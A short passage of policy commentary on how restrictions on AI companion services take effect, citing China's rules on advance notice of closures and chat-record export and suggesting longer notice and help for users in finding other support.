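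How a restriction takes effect also matters. China's measures require companies to announce a closure in advance where they can and to let users copy their chat records, but neither duty gives a lonely person someone else to talk to. A regulator that expects closures could require several months' notice and ask companies to help users find other support before the service ends.
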